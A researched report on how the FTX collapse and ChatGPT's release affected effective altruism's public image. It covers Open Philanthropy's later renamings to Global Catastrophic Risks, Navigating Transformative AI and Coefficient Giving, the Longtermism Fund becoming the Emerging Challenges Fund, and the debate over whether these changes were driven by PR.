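The FTX collapse in November 2022 could not have lowered most Americans' opinion of effective altruism, because they had never heard of it. The pollster YouGov had found much higher awareness, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* reports that the estimate dropped to 3% when researchers checked whether people really knew the term, and to about 1% under a stricter test. Polls from May 2022, before the scandal, had given roughly the same result.

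Rethink Priorities repeated the exercise with about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It asked which terms on a list they had heard of, then asked those who picked effective altruism to explain it. About 12% claimed to have heard of it, but only 1 to 2% could explain it even loosely. The list also included an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which 8% said they knew. Fewer people, 5%, claimed to have heard of longtermism, which MacAskill's team had tried to make famous in 2022. FTX was better known, at 16%, as was Bankman-Fried, at 20%.

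Of the few people who knew of effective altruism, 65 to 70% viewed it positively and 20 to 28% negatively. Among those who passed the stricter test of familiarity, people who had heard of FTX gave the movement a lower average rating than people who had not, 4.4 against 5.6. This is the most direct evidence that the scandal hurt the movement's reputation with the public, but it is weak because only about 56 people, 1% of the 5,600 surveyed, passed that test. The test also counted a mention of a scandal as knowledge of the movement, so it may have included people who knew little else about it. And Rethink Priorities did not survey the same people before and after they learned about FTX, so those who follow financial news may have liked effective altruism less to begin with.

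Interviews with students gave similar results. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers asked 233 students on American campuses who had heard of effective altruism what it meant and where they had first come across it. Only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. These questions would miss students who thought less of the movement because of the scandal but didn't mention it in their answers.

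Members of the movement reacted much more strongly. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) found that by December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy, satisfaction with the community had fallen by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale. Of the 951 people who rated their satisfaction for both before and after the crisis, 43% gave a lower score for after and 4% a higher one. Some of these scores relied on people's memory of how they had felt before, which the crisis could have coloured. More than 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders and public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with effective altruism. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) found that satisfaction had not recovered a year later, averaging 6.77 compared with 6.99 just after the collapse.

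People's behavior supports what they told the researchers. The movement's newsletter was gaining about 290 subscribers a month before November 2022 and lost about 150 a month afterwards. New pledges to give a tenth of one's income fell by about 70% in 2023. Part of the decline must have other causes. The loss of FTX's money left less to spend on recruiting, and publicity for *What We Owe the Future* had raised interest just before the collapse. Monthly visits to the movement's main website had jumped from under 20,000 to about 50,000 by October 2022 and would probably have fallen anyway.

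None of these surveys covered officials, machine learning researchers or large donors, whose opinions mattered most to AI safety organizations, so the evidence about them is anecdotal. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed, though the staff suspected these reports were somewhat exaggerated. One Forum commenter accepted that the public hardly knew of effective altruism but reported that friendly organizations had refused to be publicly associated with it. In mid-2023, people who raised money for the movement's charities guessed that donations to particular causes had barely suffered, while donations for building up effective altruism itself had suffered somewhat. If they were right, AI safety groups had a financial reason to present themselves to donors as AI safety groups rather than as part of effective altruism.

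### How the labels compare

Rethink Priorities gathered better evidence on the names themselves in three pilot studies of how people respond to different labels and descriptions, two in the United States and one in Britain. The larger American study randomly divided about 2,100 adults into three groups. The first saw only a set of terms, the second saw only descriptions of what they meant, and the third saw both. "Longtermism" did badly in all three groups. People chose it most often as the item they liked least and least often as their favourite.

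The design separates dislike of the word from dislike of the idea. Most of the terms did better once people read what they meant, because many people had been neutral about an unfamiliar phrase. Longtermism remained unpopular even when people saw only its description, which referred to influencing the future "hundreds or thousands of years away". A more appealing name for the same idea would therefore not have helped much. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in every group. Its description listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology, and was identical to the one for "existential risk reduction".

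In the British study, about 1,200 adults saw names and descriptions together, and this time the list included particular causes. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction were the most popular. Effective altruism, effective giving and action on climate change were slightly less popular, and longtermism was far less popular than any of them. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would prefer the next least popular item to longtermism. Beforehand, people betting on a prediction market had given a 72% chance that the British would like effective giving more than AI safety.

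Rethink Priorities warned against relying too heavily on three pilots. A different description of longtermism, perhaps one about grandchildren, might have done better. Longtermism had done about as well as existential risk in the earlier message tests that MacAskill had cited under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*.

FTX probably does not explain the difference between the two sets of results. The earlier tests used persuasive messages and an educated audience, while the later ones used bare terms and short descriptions with the general public. More importantly, so few people in the later studies had heard of longtermism that hardly any can have connected it with Bankman-Fried. They disliked it when they first heard of it, which supports Nanda and Alexander's complaint that the far future is a poor way to introduce people to a danger that may be close.

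### ChatGPT and the problem of timing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day *Wired* published Gebru's essay and 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Almost every survey and budget that could show how FTX's collapse affected AI safety therefore also reflects the effects of ChatGPT. Within months, millions of people had used an AI that could write essays and computer code, so people who wanted to discuss the dangers of AI no longer had to begin with a thought experiment about the distant future.

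The FTX collapse gave AI safety organizations a reason to distance themselves from effective altruism and longtermism, and after ChatGPT came out, they needed neither to get a hearing. A group that removed "longtermist" from its website in 2023 may have been embarrassed by the association, or it may have found that "AI safety" now got people's attention more easily. Its staff might not have known which reason mattered more.

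New funders also appeared in 2023. In April the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. In October a group of AI companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $10 million for safety research, and in December OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants. These funders did not care whether applicants accepted strong longtermism, so applicants would have had good reason to leave it out of their applications even if FTX had survived and Bankman-Fried were still giving away money.

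The label studies have the same problem. In the tests MacAskill cited in 2022, AI came last among the dangers. In the British study, conducted after the July 2024 general election, AI safety was among the most popular items. ChatGPT probably explains much of that rise, but the questions also differed. The earlier tests compared AI with other dangers, while the British study compared AI safety partly with abstract movements, which are easier to beat.

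The fall in pledges and subscriptions was probably caused more by FTX's collapse and the money that disappeared with it than by ChatGPT, which gave people no reason to unsubscribe from a charity newsletter or decide against giving a tenth of their income to the poor. The growth of interest in AI safety is more likely to have come from ChatGPT. By early 2025, 62% of American adults had heard of OpenAI, nearly four times as many as had heard of FTX, and awareness of FTX was declining.

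The effects of FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release are hardest to tell apart in the organizations' own names and public arguments. Internal records would help, particularly if they showed that staff had wanted a new name before November 2022 or had discussed FTX when they chose one. Pandemic preparedness groups offer another check. They shared AI safety's funders, longtermist label and connection to Bankman-Fried, and the British public liked their cause about as much. If they dropped the label just as quickly, ChatGPT can hardly have been the main reason.

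## Open Philanthropy's changes of name

In July 2022, four months before FTX went bankrupt, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote a memo arguing that people who recruit for work on existential risk should talk less about effective altruism and longtermism. Zabel led the team that funded such recruitment, and the team's name referred to both ideas. Open Philanthropy had removed those references by the end of September 2023. It renamed its AI programme in October 2025 and renamed itself a month later.

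| Date | Old name | New name | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 29 September 2023 | Longtermism (the whole team) | Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) | People can work on AI and biological risks without being longtermists |
| By 29 September 2023 | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | GCR Capacity Building | Part of the same change |
| 15 October 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI | Some people thought Open Philanthropy opposed AI, and the old name left out work on AI's benefits |
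| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | It now advised many donors, and people confused it with other organizations |

### Zabel's memo

Zabel wrote *EA and Longtermism* as a memo for a retreat and published it, lightly edited, on 2 June 2023. Her priority was to help humanity through the arrival of transformative technologies, above all advanced AI, and she no longer thought that effective altruism or longtermism was a crux for that work. She offered this argument as her own hypothesis, not as Open Philanthropy's position.

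Most of Zabel's colleagues had come to existential risk in stages. They wanted to help others as much as possible, then encountered arguments about the far future, and then concluded that AI and engineered pandemics mattered most. They had been leading newcomers along the same path. Zabel suspected this approach lost good people who found the early stages too utilitarian or too philosophical. Such people might appear to agree and then take a job that excited them more.

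She asked her readers to imagine waking up in 2022 with no memory of how they had entered the field, and hearing the arguments that an existential catastrophe might be close. She doubted they would invent effective altruism and longtermism as the best way to recruit others. She thought they would more likely begin with the danger, as Nanda and Alexander had already advised, and say that preventing it was good and noble.

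Zabel cited both of them and described what had changed. Ten years earlier, existential risks had seemed less imminent, so people were more likely to need effective altruism or longtermism to prioritize them. Since then, AI had advanced, and more credible people had made better arguments about its dangers. Covid-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to take seriously and shown respected institutions coping badly.

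Zabel also thought it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism while expecting them to end up somewhere more specific. She thought the movement had become uncomfortably broad for its members. Some wanted to discuss freely whether insects are sentient, while others, working on a policy problem in the US government, needed to look respectable. Some people in global health and animal welfare felt the existential risk camp was hurting their reputation.

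Her strongest counterargument was that the old approach had worked. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through effective altruism. She knew of relatively few who had joined because of the message about existential risk alone, though she noted in 2023 that this had become less true. Effective altruism also had likeable ideas and success stories, such as helping the global poor, which made existential risk seem less weird. Some colleagues particularly wanted people with broad altruistic values to be involved when transformative AI arrived. "Existential risk" is also not a very natural category, so perhaps recruiters should simply talk about AI safety or biosecurity.

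Zabel proposed only a "medium-sized reallocation" away from recruiting through effective altruism for a few years, not that everyone stop doing it. She did not want people to give up either term where it was accurate. She also thought that reducing existential risk might not always serve the goals of effective altruists and longtermists. For example, the wellbeing of digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences of their own) could turn out to matter more than preventing AI from pursuing the wrong goals, and the two aims could conflict.

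Jelle Donders, who commented on the memo, worried about this kind of conflict. People who want to do the most good will work on existential risk only as long as it is the best option, while people who joined only to prevent extinction have less reason to check whether it still is. Another commenter pointed out that if the movement had committed to one message in the early 2010s, it would have told people to give to effective charities, and might have taken much longer to discover AI risk. These are good objections to replacing the old message, but Zabel had proposed keeping it and trying others alongside it.

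A commenter named Vanessa was the kind of person Zabel hoped to attract. Vanessa had made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission, but she wasn't a longtermist and wasn't sure she was an effective altruist. She thought an event that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad as extinction, while longtermists would consider it far less bad.

When others later suggested that such changes were public relations, Zabel replied that hers mostly wasn't, and pointed out that she had shared a draft of the argument in the summer of 2022. She added that she had since come to expect transformative AI sooner, and that this was a large part of why she preferred "GCR" to "longtermism". Because she shared the draft before FTX collapsed, she can't have invented the argument to escape the scandal. But the draft doesn't explain why she waited eleven months to publish it, or why Open Philanthropy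 acted on the same idea in 2023.

In bracketed notes on the published version, Zabel wrote that AI progress now seemed a stronger consideration than the other changes she had listed, which suggests that it was the main reason. She also thought that the gap in public image between effective altruism and existential risk had "closed a lot over the last year, and maybe is totally gone". If she wrote that in 2023, the FTX collapse is the obvious explanation. The line is not in brackets, so it may date from 2022, but she had made other light edits.

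### From "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks"

In March 2022 Zabel's team was still called "Longtermist EA Movement-Building", the name in the title of its report that month. Open Philanthropy also kept using the word "longtermist" for a while after FTX collapsed. It paused most of its new longtermist commitments in November 2022, and Karnofsky (2023) still called them longtermist when he announced the end of the pause on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Open Philanthropy was publicly using the new name, "Global Catastrophic Risks", by 29 September, when *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks teams* (2023) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

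A few weeks later, a reader asked the reason for the new name in a public question-and-answer session, *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023). Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, answered that people don't need to be longtermists to work on risks from AI or biology, and that staff had picked the name from a few contenders after a survey. She saw no sharp break in how the team had been operating and did not think the change implied a new strategy. Her colleague Luke Muehlhauser added that "global catastrophic risks" had been the original name for this part of Open Philanthropy, and linked to posts from 2015 and 2018.

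Cotra's reason closely matches Zabel's memo, which had been circulating for over a year, so it is probably sincere. It also applies to pandemics as much as to AI. Open Philanthropy dropped "longtermism" for its biosecurity and AI work at the same time, which suggests that ChatGPT wasn't the whole explanation. This is weak evidence, though, because both programmes belonged to one team, which could have only one name.

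Changes in management may also have mattered, although nobody at Open Philanthropy gave them as a reason. "Longtermism" had been the name of Karnofsky's half of the organization since 2021. In autumn 2023 Open Philanthropy told its newsletter readers that Berger was now the sole chief executive and that Karnofsky had become director of AI strategy. Muehlhauser said that Karnofsky was working on independent projects, that the AI teams no longer reported to him and that he didn't approve their grants. Staff were also moving between the two halves, and most members of a new team that compared the catastrophic risks with one another had been working on global health and wellbeing less than a year earlier.

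The capacity-building team continued to give long-term reasons for its work that covered much more than the deaths of people now alive. On the hiring page that used the new name, Open Philanthropy described the team as concerned with problems that could "eliminate or drastically worsen the future of sentient life".

An objection that Arepo, a Forum user, had raised under Zabel's memo also applied to the new name. Arepo argued that a recruiter who warns people that they and their families may die should care about nuclear war and pandemics that kill 90% of humanity, not only the few events that could kill everyone. By that reasoning, a team named after global catastrophic risks should fund work on a wider range of dangers than a longtermist team would. Open Philanthropy advertised for a "Cause X" contractor to study risks from nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and climate change. But Chris Bakerlee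 of its biosecurity team expected AI and biosecurity to remain higher priorities, as they had been when the team was called Longtermism.

In April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $88,240 for experiments on how people react to different ways of branding effective altruism and longtermism, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record, *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*. The team had already been using its new name for at least six months, so these experiments can't have guided the choice of name.

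### Politico and the policy fellows

On 13 October 2023, two weeks after the hiring announcement, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created in 2022". Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Each of the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

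Open Philanthropy also funded the think tanks that advised Congress. The RAND Corporation had received $15.5 million from it that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million in two grants since 2019.

The critics quoted by Politico made two complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought it might lead them to require licences for advanced AI, which would protect the leading companies from competition. The second complaint was about secrecy and conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying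 fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the organization had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. He rejected the idea that money motivated its funders or grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the large companies that build them and so help smaller rivals. Many experts disputed this. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, answered that the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their views on long-term risks. Both Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other organizations also pay for congressional fellows.

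Politico found a document that complicates these replies. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview, so the document doesn't show that anyone applied a test of belief. But Open Philanthropy was already using the phrase "global catastrophic risks" with a Washington audience before FTX collapsed, and more than a year before the team took it as a name.

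The article introduced effective altruism as "a movement made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", which linked people who had never worked with him to the scandal. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) picked up the story in *Fortune*, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, sceptical researchers complained that "hundreds of millions of EA dollars" were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

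Open Philanthropy was already using the team's new name when the coverage appeared, so the coverage can't have prompted it. But the coverage did make distance from effective altruism more valuable, at least for grantees. A fellow in a Senate office now had to expect questions about who was paying her and what her funders believed. Zabel had anticipated this problem when she wrote about policy staff who needed to look respectable.

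Open Philanthropy had less to gain from distancing itself from effective altruism. Its critics objected to its money and to ties they considered hidden, and a funder that drops "effective altruism" from its team names can look as if it is trying to hide those ties further. The coverage also continued after the name changes. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon's links to effective altruism "run deep" and cited the original grant.

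### From "risks" to "transformative AI"

The next change addressed a different problem with the organization's image. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), first published under the name Open Philanthropy, announced on 15 October that the organization would rename its "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" programme "Navigating Transformative AI". Because most of the programme's grants aimed to reduce risks, some people had concluded that Open Philanthropy opposed AI or even technological progress in general. To correct them, it pointed out that it was a major funder of scientific research and of policies for economic growth.

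In the announcement, Open Philanthropy also gave a reason beyond image, which was that some of the best opportunities might lie in securing very good outcomes from AI, such as faster scientific discovery and better health. It admitted it could have described this as reducing the risk of missing those outcomes, but thought a plainer name would serve its audience better. It also preferred a shorter name that expressed what it was for instead of what it was against.

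The programme did not close any area of grantmaking or change how it chose grants. On LessWrong, a forum where many readers think AI is likely to kill everyone, Open Philanthropy added that it had not changed its estimate of the chance of losing control of AI, and still found human extinction from such a loss of control "scarily plausible". But it did not think this danger overwhelmed every other risk and benefit, and it was considering work on "better futures", which aims to make the future go well, not only to avoid disaster.

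By its own account, Open Philanthropy chose the new name partly to change what people thought of it. But the old name had mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism, and the new one dropped the word "risks". Longtermists have good reason to welcome that, because if the future is enormous, its quality matters as well as its survival. Work on better futures suits their view at least as well as the narrower programme did.

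### Coefficient Giving

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by the organization's director of communications, traces the decision to a review that began after the director joined in the summer of 2024. For most of its history the organization had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had since begun to raise money from others, including more than $125 million from a dozen partners to reduce lead poisoning, but many outsiders still thought the two organizations were the same.

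The word "Open" had also become a problem. The founders chose it in 2014 partly because they published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice that ended as the organization grew. Journalists had arrived at meetings thinking that Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI, and potential grantees had mistaken it for George Soros's Open Society Foundations. In February 2025 the leadership agreed to look for a new name but to keep the old one if they found nothing better. A naming agency suggested "Coefficient", a number that multiplies the term next to it.

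None of these reasons mentions FTX or longtermism, and neither does Berger's launch essay, which described plans to advise more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Funding figures support the stated reason, since donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million through the organization in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025. In an interview with Stanford PACS, Tuna said the new name marked a new chapter for "an explicitly multidonor organization".

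FTX's collapse may still have contributed to the change of name, through the loss of a funder rather than through embarrassment. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of subjects that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures* said that this had sped up Open Philanthropy's search for other donors. In the comments, Moskovitz recalled that when FTX appeared, the movement had seemed to be gaining a plurality of funders, and that after FTX went he "became quite fixated on this topic again". If Bankman-Fried's fortune had been real, Open Philanthropy might have searched less urgently for the partners who gave it a reason to change its name. However, it had always hoped to advise many donors, so it might have found such partners and changed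 its name anyway.

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum wanted to know whether the new name changed the organization's relationship with their movement. Coefficient Giving answered "Nope" and said it would keep funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. It turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join, which split the capacity-building team's work between two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. The team's members, structure and work stayed the same. Coefficient Giving continued to advertise jobs in "GCR Capacity Building", the name Open Philanthropy had chosen in 2023.

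### What changed besides the names

Some of the five possible changes are easy to check. The words changed, and Berger replaced Karnofsky as the person in charge. The reasons changed less. Staff still funded AI safety because they feared an existential catastrophe. Spending is harder to judge, because Open Philanthropy relabelled its old grants along with its teams. Open Philanthropy's *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects* records a July 2022 grant of $85,000 to help effective altruism grow, but lists it under GCR Capacity Building, a heading that came into use later. Comparing grants by heading therefore doesn't distinguish a new label from a new kind of grant.

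The team's largest known expansion came before it changed its name, in 2022, when it gave more than $100 million, over twice as much as in 2021. The money already supported both effective altruism and training in AI safety, though the total does not show how much went to each. Large grants went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, to the careers charity 80,000 Hours and to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. Smaller grants went to student AI alignment groups at Harvard and MIT and to online courses in AI safety and biosecurity.

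Effective altruism groups did not lose their funding when the team dropped their name. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the Centre for Effective Altruism to become independent of its parent charity in May 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can — General Support* lists some of the grants under the new heading:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | General support, mostly for LessWrong and new projects | $2,960,000 over two years |
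| Giving What We Can | General support | $600,000 |
| Cambridge Biosecurity Hub | Support including a course on biosecurity | about $34,700 |
| AI Safety Hungary | Seminars and other training | $22,450 |

The sums don't represent the whole programme, which had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million by Open Philanthropy's last count under that heading. But they show that "capacity building" still included promoting a pledge to give to charity, which has no special connection with AI. The stated aims of Coefficient Giving's fund for catastrophic risk opportunities include strengthening the effective altruism movement.

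Training in AI safety outside effective altruism was growing at the same time. In 2023 the capacity-building team advertised for someone to handle a "large and increasing" number of grant applications for such work. Earlier grants had paid for the nonprofit BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals course and for a programme that teaches machine learning skills to aspiring alignment researchers. The AI governance team aimed to give away more than $100 million a year, more than twice one estimate of Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety in 2023.

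This looks like the reallocation Zabel had asked for, but the new name and FTX can't explain all of it. In March 2022, *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022) had already listed projects to support the AI safety field among the areas she hoped to fund. The rapid progress of AI would have brought in more applicants under any name. Later comparisons will be harder because Coefficient Giving has replaced its central grants database with separate lists of featured grants for each fund.

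The donors changed less than the new name suggests. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of it from donors other than Good Ventures, according to BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*. The two joint funds it promoted most were for lead poisoning and economic growth. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had earlier estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, replied that this was wrong, particularly for his AI governance team, which often recommended projects to other donors.

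Good Ventures did begin to use its control differently. According to Habryka's account, as summarized on Longterm Wiki, Moskovitz's concern for his reputation had constrained grants since mid-2023, a few months before the Longtermism team's new name appeared. Open Philanthropy disputed this, and Habryka was not neutral, because he had lost funding for some of his projects. Moskovitz called "PR risk" too narrow an explanation and wrote that energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence were more limited than money. But he did want distance from the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong that overlaps with effective altruism, because he disliked its tolerance for fringe opinions. He wrote that he could not control the norms of effective altruists, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

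The decision on digital minds came closest to being one on which the moral views might differ. Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore whether AI systems could matter morally, but in 2024 Good Ventures declined to fund the research. A longtermist who expects most future minds to be digital would consider this a serious loss, while someone who counts only people alive today might not mind. But Moskovitz still held the longtermist view of the question. He wrote that he considered digital minds within the circle of moral concern and hoped another donor would fund the research. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was open to funding it after all.

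Open Philanthropy also showed little sign of becoming more eager to speed up AI development, as a funder that had stopped caring about the far future might. In the month it stressed its enthusiasm for technology, it also told LessWrong readers that it still wanted AI laboratories to have "emergency brake" mechanisms.

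## The Longtermism Fund's new name and whether AI safety needs longtermism

In November 2023, two months after Open Philanthropy began using its team's new name, a small public fund called the Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Hundreds of ordinary donors had given to it under the old name, so the change raised the question of whether the fund was still being honest with donors about the reasons for the work they paid for.

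### How the fund changed its name

Giving What We Can started the fund in August 2022 and asked Longview Philanthropy, a London organization that advises large donors, to choose the grants. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* presented the fund as a "call to action" for people who had just discovered longtermism, many of them through MacAskill's book. The founders thought that in the best case it might grow like GiveWell, which directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year and has had more than 100,000 donors.

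The older Long-Term Future Fund mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects, which outsiders often found hard to understand. The new fund would favour larger organizations whose work was easier to explain. One person who helped plan it was glad to have an option that was "less weird" than the older fund. This person thought good projects that were hard to explain could still get money from the older fund or from FTX's regranting programme. The FTX programme ended three months later.

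Longview was openly longtermist at the time. Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, *Longview Philanthropy*, called it "a longtermist grantmaking organization". The entry listed its core areas in March 2022 as existential risk, institutions for future generations and research on global priorities.

In 2023 Giving What We Can began evaluating the organizations that advise donors, including Longview. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, explains that this created a conflict of interest, because Giving What We Can had started the fund and still wrote its grant reports. Partway through the evaluation it gave up that role and Longview took full ownership. The fund then got its new name, and Giving What We Can told past donors on 28 November. Townsend assured readers that this was not a "material change to the fund's grantmaking".

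The conflict of interest explains the handover but not the new name, since Longview could have taken over the fund without renaming it. Both organizations belonged to Effective Ventures, which had taken FTX money, so both had reason to worry about their reputations. But nothing in Townsend's account shows that this worry was the deciding reason for the new name.

At about the same time, Giving What We Can renamed one of its main cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". It also set up a Risks and Resilience Fund for donors to that area and planned to split the money equally between the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which kept its name. Townsend acknowledged that improving the long-term future and reducing catastrophic risks are different aims, but noted that most current work on the first is work on the second.

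The fund's description changed more slowly than its name. In April 2024, Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page still described the fund as supporting work to "safeguard the long-term future of humanity". By February 2026, Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page referred to "global security risks from emerging technologies", but an answer further down still mentioned "other longtermist projects".

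One of these edits changed the fund's stated purpose as well as its wording. Under its old name, the fund aimed both to reduce existential and catastrophic risks and to promote, improve and implement "key longtermist ideas". Only the first aim remained on the April 2024 page.

### The grants before and after

If the fund had replaced its priorities, its grants should show it. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) and *Longtermism Fund* (2023) report the two rounds of grants under the old name, and Longview Philanthropy's *2024 Report* lists the grants from the first full year under the new one. The grants compare as follows when sorted by cause.

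| Cause | December 2022 and August 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $400,000 (54%) | $733,000 (57%) |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | $240,000 (33%) | none separately |
| Nuclear weapons | $67,000 (9%) | $210,000 (16%) |
| Policy work across several causes | none | $350,000 (27%) |
| General longtermist research | $30,000 (4%) | none |
| Total | $737,000 | $1,293,000 |

The table leaves out three grants from 2023, worth $170,000, for which Longview gave only the year.

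A little over half of the money went to AI work under both names. The largest early grant, $220,000, went to ARC Evals (now METR), which tests whether new AI models have dangerous abilities. Other grants supported Harvard researchers studying how AI systems work internally and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. In 2024 the AI money went to six European civil society groups invited to help draft the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. The $350,000 for work across several causes included $150,000 for the Horizon Institute, the organization behind the congressional fellows in Politico's story.

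The money thus moved from research towards policy, but the new name doesn't explain the shift well. Longview said the European groups needed money quickly and from many sources, so that they could remain independent of any single interest group. The fund's two tests for grants in 2024 were whether a range of donors would understand the case for a project and whether the project would benefit from having many funders. It had used much the same tests in 2022, except that the case then had to make sense to "most donors interested in longtermism".

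Before the renaming, only one grant went to explicitly longtermist work, $30,000 for Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team. Longview justified even that grant by citing the team's research on existential risks. The August 2023 round included no such grant, although the fund still had its old name. If the fund lost interest in longtermist ideas as such, it did so before the name change.

The number of donors grew from 295 in December 2022 to 598 in August 2023. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) counted 2,171 donors in 2025, who gave $1.5 million. The new name may have helped, but the number had already doubled under the old one, and interest in AI was rising generally.

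Longview decided to close the fund in 2026, after it had granted a little over $3.5 million. In the closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview Philanthropy explained that a public fund takes a lot of time and that it was better at advising major donors. The figures support this. Longview's private AI fund, which is open to people giving more than $100,000, paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. That is about three times what the public fund granted in four years.

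Longview wrote in the closing notice that it had launched the public fund so that anyone could support work on "extreme risks from emerging technologies". This describes the grants fairly but leaves out the fund's original purpose, which was to give people who had just heard of longtermism a way to act on it.

Longview still had longtermist reasons for some of its work, though it no longer used them to appeal to the public. Its private Digital Sentience Fund, for example, supports work on the possible wellbeing of AI systems. In a discussion below Longview's 2025 post, the fund's manager, Zach Freitas-Groff, said he was working towards "making the long-term future go well" if AI does not take over.

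### Tom Barnes's charge and the replies

Barnes (2023) objected to such changes in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 November, the day before Giving What We Can wrote to the fund's donors. Barnes worked at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, and had commented on a draft of Townsend's evaluation. Founders Pledge already had a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, so he was presumably objecting to the switch rather than to the phrase itself.

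He listed several signs of a general shift, including Open Philanthropy's renamed team, Zabel's memo, Giving What We Can's new fund, the Longtermism Fund's new name and conversations with people in the field. He guessed that the changes were "(almost entirely) driven by PR concerns about longtermism". He expected them to attract more donors and workers, which a longtermist should welcome. But if the organizations' motives were still longtermist, he thought it was "somewhat deceptive" to give the public a different reason. He also found it disorienting that a community that had promoted longtermism so loudly in 2022 had nearly disowned the word a year later, with hardly any mention of the change.

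Barnes also had a practical worry. Suppose work on catastrophes is the best use of money only if future generations matter a great deal, and people later find good reasons to reject that view. Altruists who understood the original argument would move to global health or animal welfare, but those who had heard only about catastrophes would carry on, unaware that the argument had failed.

Townsend, who worked for Giving What We Can, answered that its change "really was not based on PR". The charity wanted a category that donors with different values could share. One donor might support the work to protect future generations, and another because a catastrophe in the next few decades could kill people alive today. The charity would still consider recommending projects that made sense only to longtermists. Townsend said Zabel's memo and similar posts had helped persuade the charity. He also said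 it had stopped managing the Longtermism Fund's communications for independence, not because of the brand. Speaking only for himself, he was disappointed by the move away from longtermism and agreed with Barnes that it had real implications for priorities.

Vanessa, the non-longtermist who had commented on Zabel's memo, objected that the phrase "PR concerns" implied that everyone doing the work was a longtermist who talked about catastrophes to appeal to the public. She did technical AI safety research and expected other non-longtermists to join, so she thought the new language described an actual coalition.

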